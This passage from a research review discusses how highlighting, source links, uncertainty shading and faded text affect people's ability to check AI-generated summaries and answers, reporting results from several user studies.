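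A highlighted route is easy to check because it is a complete solution, and it is wrong if the line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer failed this test. Readers have no such test for a shaded word and must judge it against the text around it. The researchers acknowledge this difference and leave open whether their results apply to highlights that mark the words behind a prediction.

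Even a highlighted route through a maze gives only a partial check. Fok and Weld point out that a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no valid route exists. Similarly, a highlighted passage that fails to support a claim about a contract doesn't prove the claim false, because the evidence may be in another clause.

### Links from claims to their sources

Tools based on language models often link the claims in an answer to passages in a source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested such links on GPT-4 summaries of medical notes. The summary and the note appear side by side. When the reader hovers over a claim in the summary, the software highlights the matching passage in the note. A claim that GPT-4 invented may have no link, or it may link to a related passage that contradicts it.

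The study had 21 participants, most of them from a university's advisory council for patients and families, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 20 who finished. Each participant answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about notes whose summaries doctors had checked. They had the links for half of the questions in each set. Every question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others.

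| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, checked summaries | 75% | 90% |
| Minutes per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Minutes per question, all summaries | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The gain on summaries with errors, from 5 correct answers out of 40 to 28, is far larger than any that heatmaps have achieved in experiments. The gain on checked summaries could be due to chance. People were also faster with links but not significantly more confident, so those who missed nearly all the errors without links were about as sure of their answers as those who caught most of them with links.

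People would probably catch fewer errors at work than they did in the experiment. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to notice where the summary and the note disagreed, which led them towards the faulty claims. A reviewer approving a whole summary has no such question as a guide and must decide which of its many links to follow.

GPT-4 wrote the summary first, and separate prompts then split it into claims and linked each claim to a passage in the note. Each link showed where the note discussed a claim, but the model may not have used that passage when it wrote the summary, so the links were not faithful explanations. Readers could still check whether the claim and the passage agreed, which supports the view that checking one answer doesn't require a faithful highlight.

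### When the evidence is real but the answer is wrong

A link can lead to a real passage that doesn't fully support the claim. Medical experts reviewed 159 of the links, drawn from ten notes, and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. On average, three of the roughly 16 links in each note were flawed. In one case, the summary's "sore throat and cough" linked to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both symptoms. Other links led to only one of two relevant sentences.

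Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an incorrect link could make a false claim look true. This danger is greatest for readers who see that a claim has a source but don't open it. Checking every link in advance would be slow. The experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one summary and its links, although the note was about 300 words and would take about a minute to read.

People may open fewer sources at work than in a laboratory. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time when thinking aloud for researchers, but 25.8% of the time in an online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, so being observed may not explain the whole gap. Still, a trial that gives people a strong reason to open sources could overestimate how many errors those sources would expose in everyday use.

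Opening the source may not help if the mistake is in the reasoning. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models marked the important facts in a question and then marked the same facts where they appeared in the answer. Software showed each pair in a matching colour. People took an average of 47 seconds to check an answer with the colours and 62 seconds without them. Participants under time pressure also became better at recognising right answers, but the colours tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

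For example, suppose a shop cuts a price of £40 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 10%. A model adds the discounts, takes 35% off and answers £26. The correct price is £40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = £27. Every number taken from the question would have the same colour in the question and the answer. The colours help the reader check that the model copied the facts correctly, but the reader still has to check the calculation. With the medical summaries, the error was often a claim that contradicted its source, so comparing the two was enough to find it.

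Asking five models from 2024 for these marks also raised their average accuracy by two to three percentage points on arithmetic, question answering, logical reasoning and long texts. A developer would have to weigh this gain against readers missing more of the remaining errors. The right choice depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each missed error does, so Nguyen and colleagues' summary of their findings doesn't settle it.

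### Marking doubtful words

Uncertainty highlighting marks the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong, so that people know where to check. The usual source for these marks is the probability that the model gave each token when it generated the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combined the probabilities *p* of a word's tokens as follows:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of log *p*)

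Suppose a model splits "listeria" into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. The formula gives an uncertainty of 1 − √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.30, and the software shades the word light red.

But this probability measures uncertainty about the next word, not about a fact. If "often" and "usually" fit a sentence equally well, each may get a probability of about 0.50, although neither would make the sentence false. A model can also give a high probability to a false word, which then stays unshaded.

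*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested a different kind of mark with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. They worked with no marks, with marks on the lowest-probability tokens, and with marks on the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would edit. The marks on predicted edits helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes. These marks show which code is likely to need editing rather than how the first model chose its tokens. Participants wanted to know why a token was marked and to control how many marks appeared.

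In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people who did not work in medicine answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of gpt-4o-mini, a small language model. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong, and participants could open links or search the internet before deciding. They were divided into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded in red.

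| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the doubtful words made people more likely to accept the AI's answers. Overall agreement rose significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Because half the answers were wrong, the effects of these two increases on accuracy cancelled out. Neither accuracy nor time taken differed significantly between any of the groups.

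Surprisingly, marking uncertain words increased agreement, possibly because people took the unshaded words as approved. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong, so a wrong answer may have contained few darkly shaded words. The experiment did not test this explanation. Some participants described the shading as a guide to what they should verify, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the other displays.

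By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and they searched the internet less. They did not accept more answers, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, their judgement was no more accurate than that of people who checked outside sources more often.

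These results can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the displays also differed in format and the scores came from different methods. The model stated its own uncertainty for the single score and for the reasoning steps, while the shading used token probabilities. The researchers defend this as realistic because tools need different methods for different levels of detail. Still, shaded words might have worked better with more accurate scores.

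Designers could also start from what readers doubt. For the design of *U-Lens* (2026), participants marked passages in long AI answers that seemed uncertain to them, and explained what they might do next and what information would help. This approach could reveal doubts that token probabilities miss, but readers won't mark an error they find convincing.

### Lawyers' views on faded text

Software can also direct attention by fading the less important words instead of colouring the important ones. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, showed such a tool to 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. The tool displays less important words in lighter shades of grey, and the darker words still form grammatical sentences. It keeps the full text on the page and adds no words.

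Ten participants preferred the faded text to an AI-generated summary, and four preferred the summary. Those who liked the faded text valued seeing the original wording. One complained of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out". Several expected to read faster, and one said the tool would let them skip the first reading.

But many participants feared that it would fade words with legal force, such as "at least", or hide the difference between "must" and "may". One would use it only after reading the whole document, and another called it "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. A third participant found the grey words hard to ignore and kept trying to read everything, which would cancel any time saved.

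These are first impressions of a demonstration. The sample texts were research papers on computing, and after the first interview Swoopes and colleagues stopped asking participants to use the tools themselves, so the interviews can't show whether lawyers would read faster or miss important words. The fear of missing something is realistic, though, since 15 of the 22 already skimmed long documents often or very often. One of them described skimming as an invitation to make mistakes.

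Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that source links could discourage people from reading the whole source. Two of their participants wanted help with passages in the medical notes that the summary did not mention. When the reader holds down a key, the tool highlights every passage in the note that is linked to the summary, so the reader can check the remaining text for anything important the summary may have left out. The Thomson Reuters editors disliked source highlights partly because they could not show what a summary had missed. This feature might partly meet that objection, but Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test it separately.

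Some of the lawyers asked for software that flags unusual wording in a contract. A reviewer could check a flag by comparing the clause with the standard version, much as the patients compared a summary with a note. But the reviewer would still have to decide whether the difference mattered, and the software wouldn't flag a standard clause that was wrong for a particular deal.
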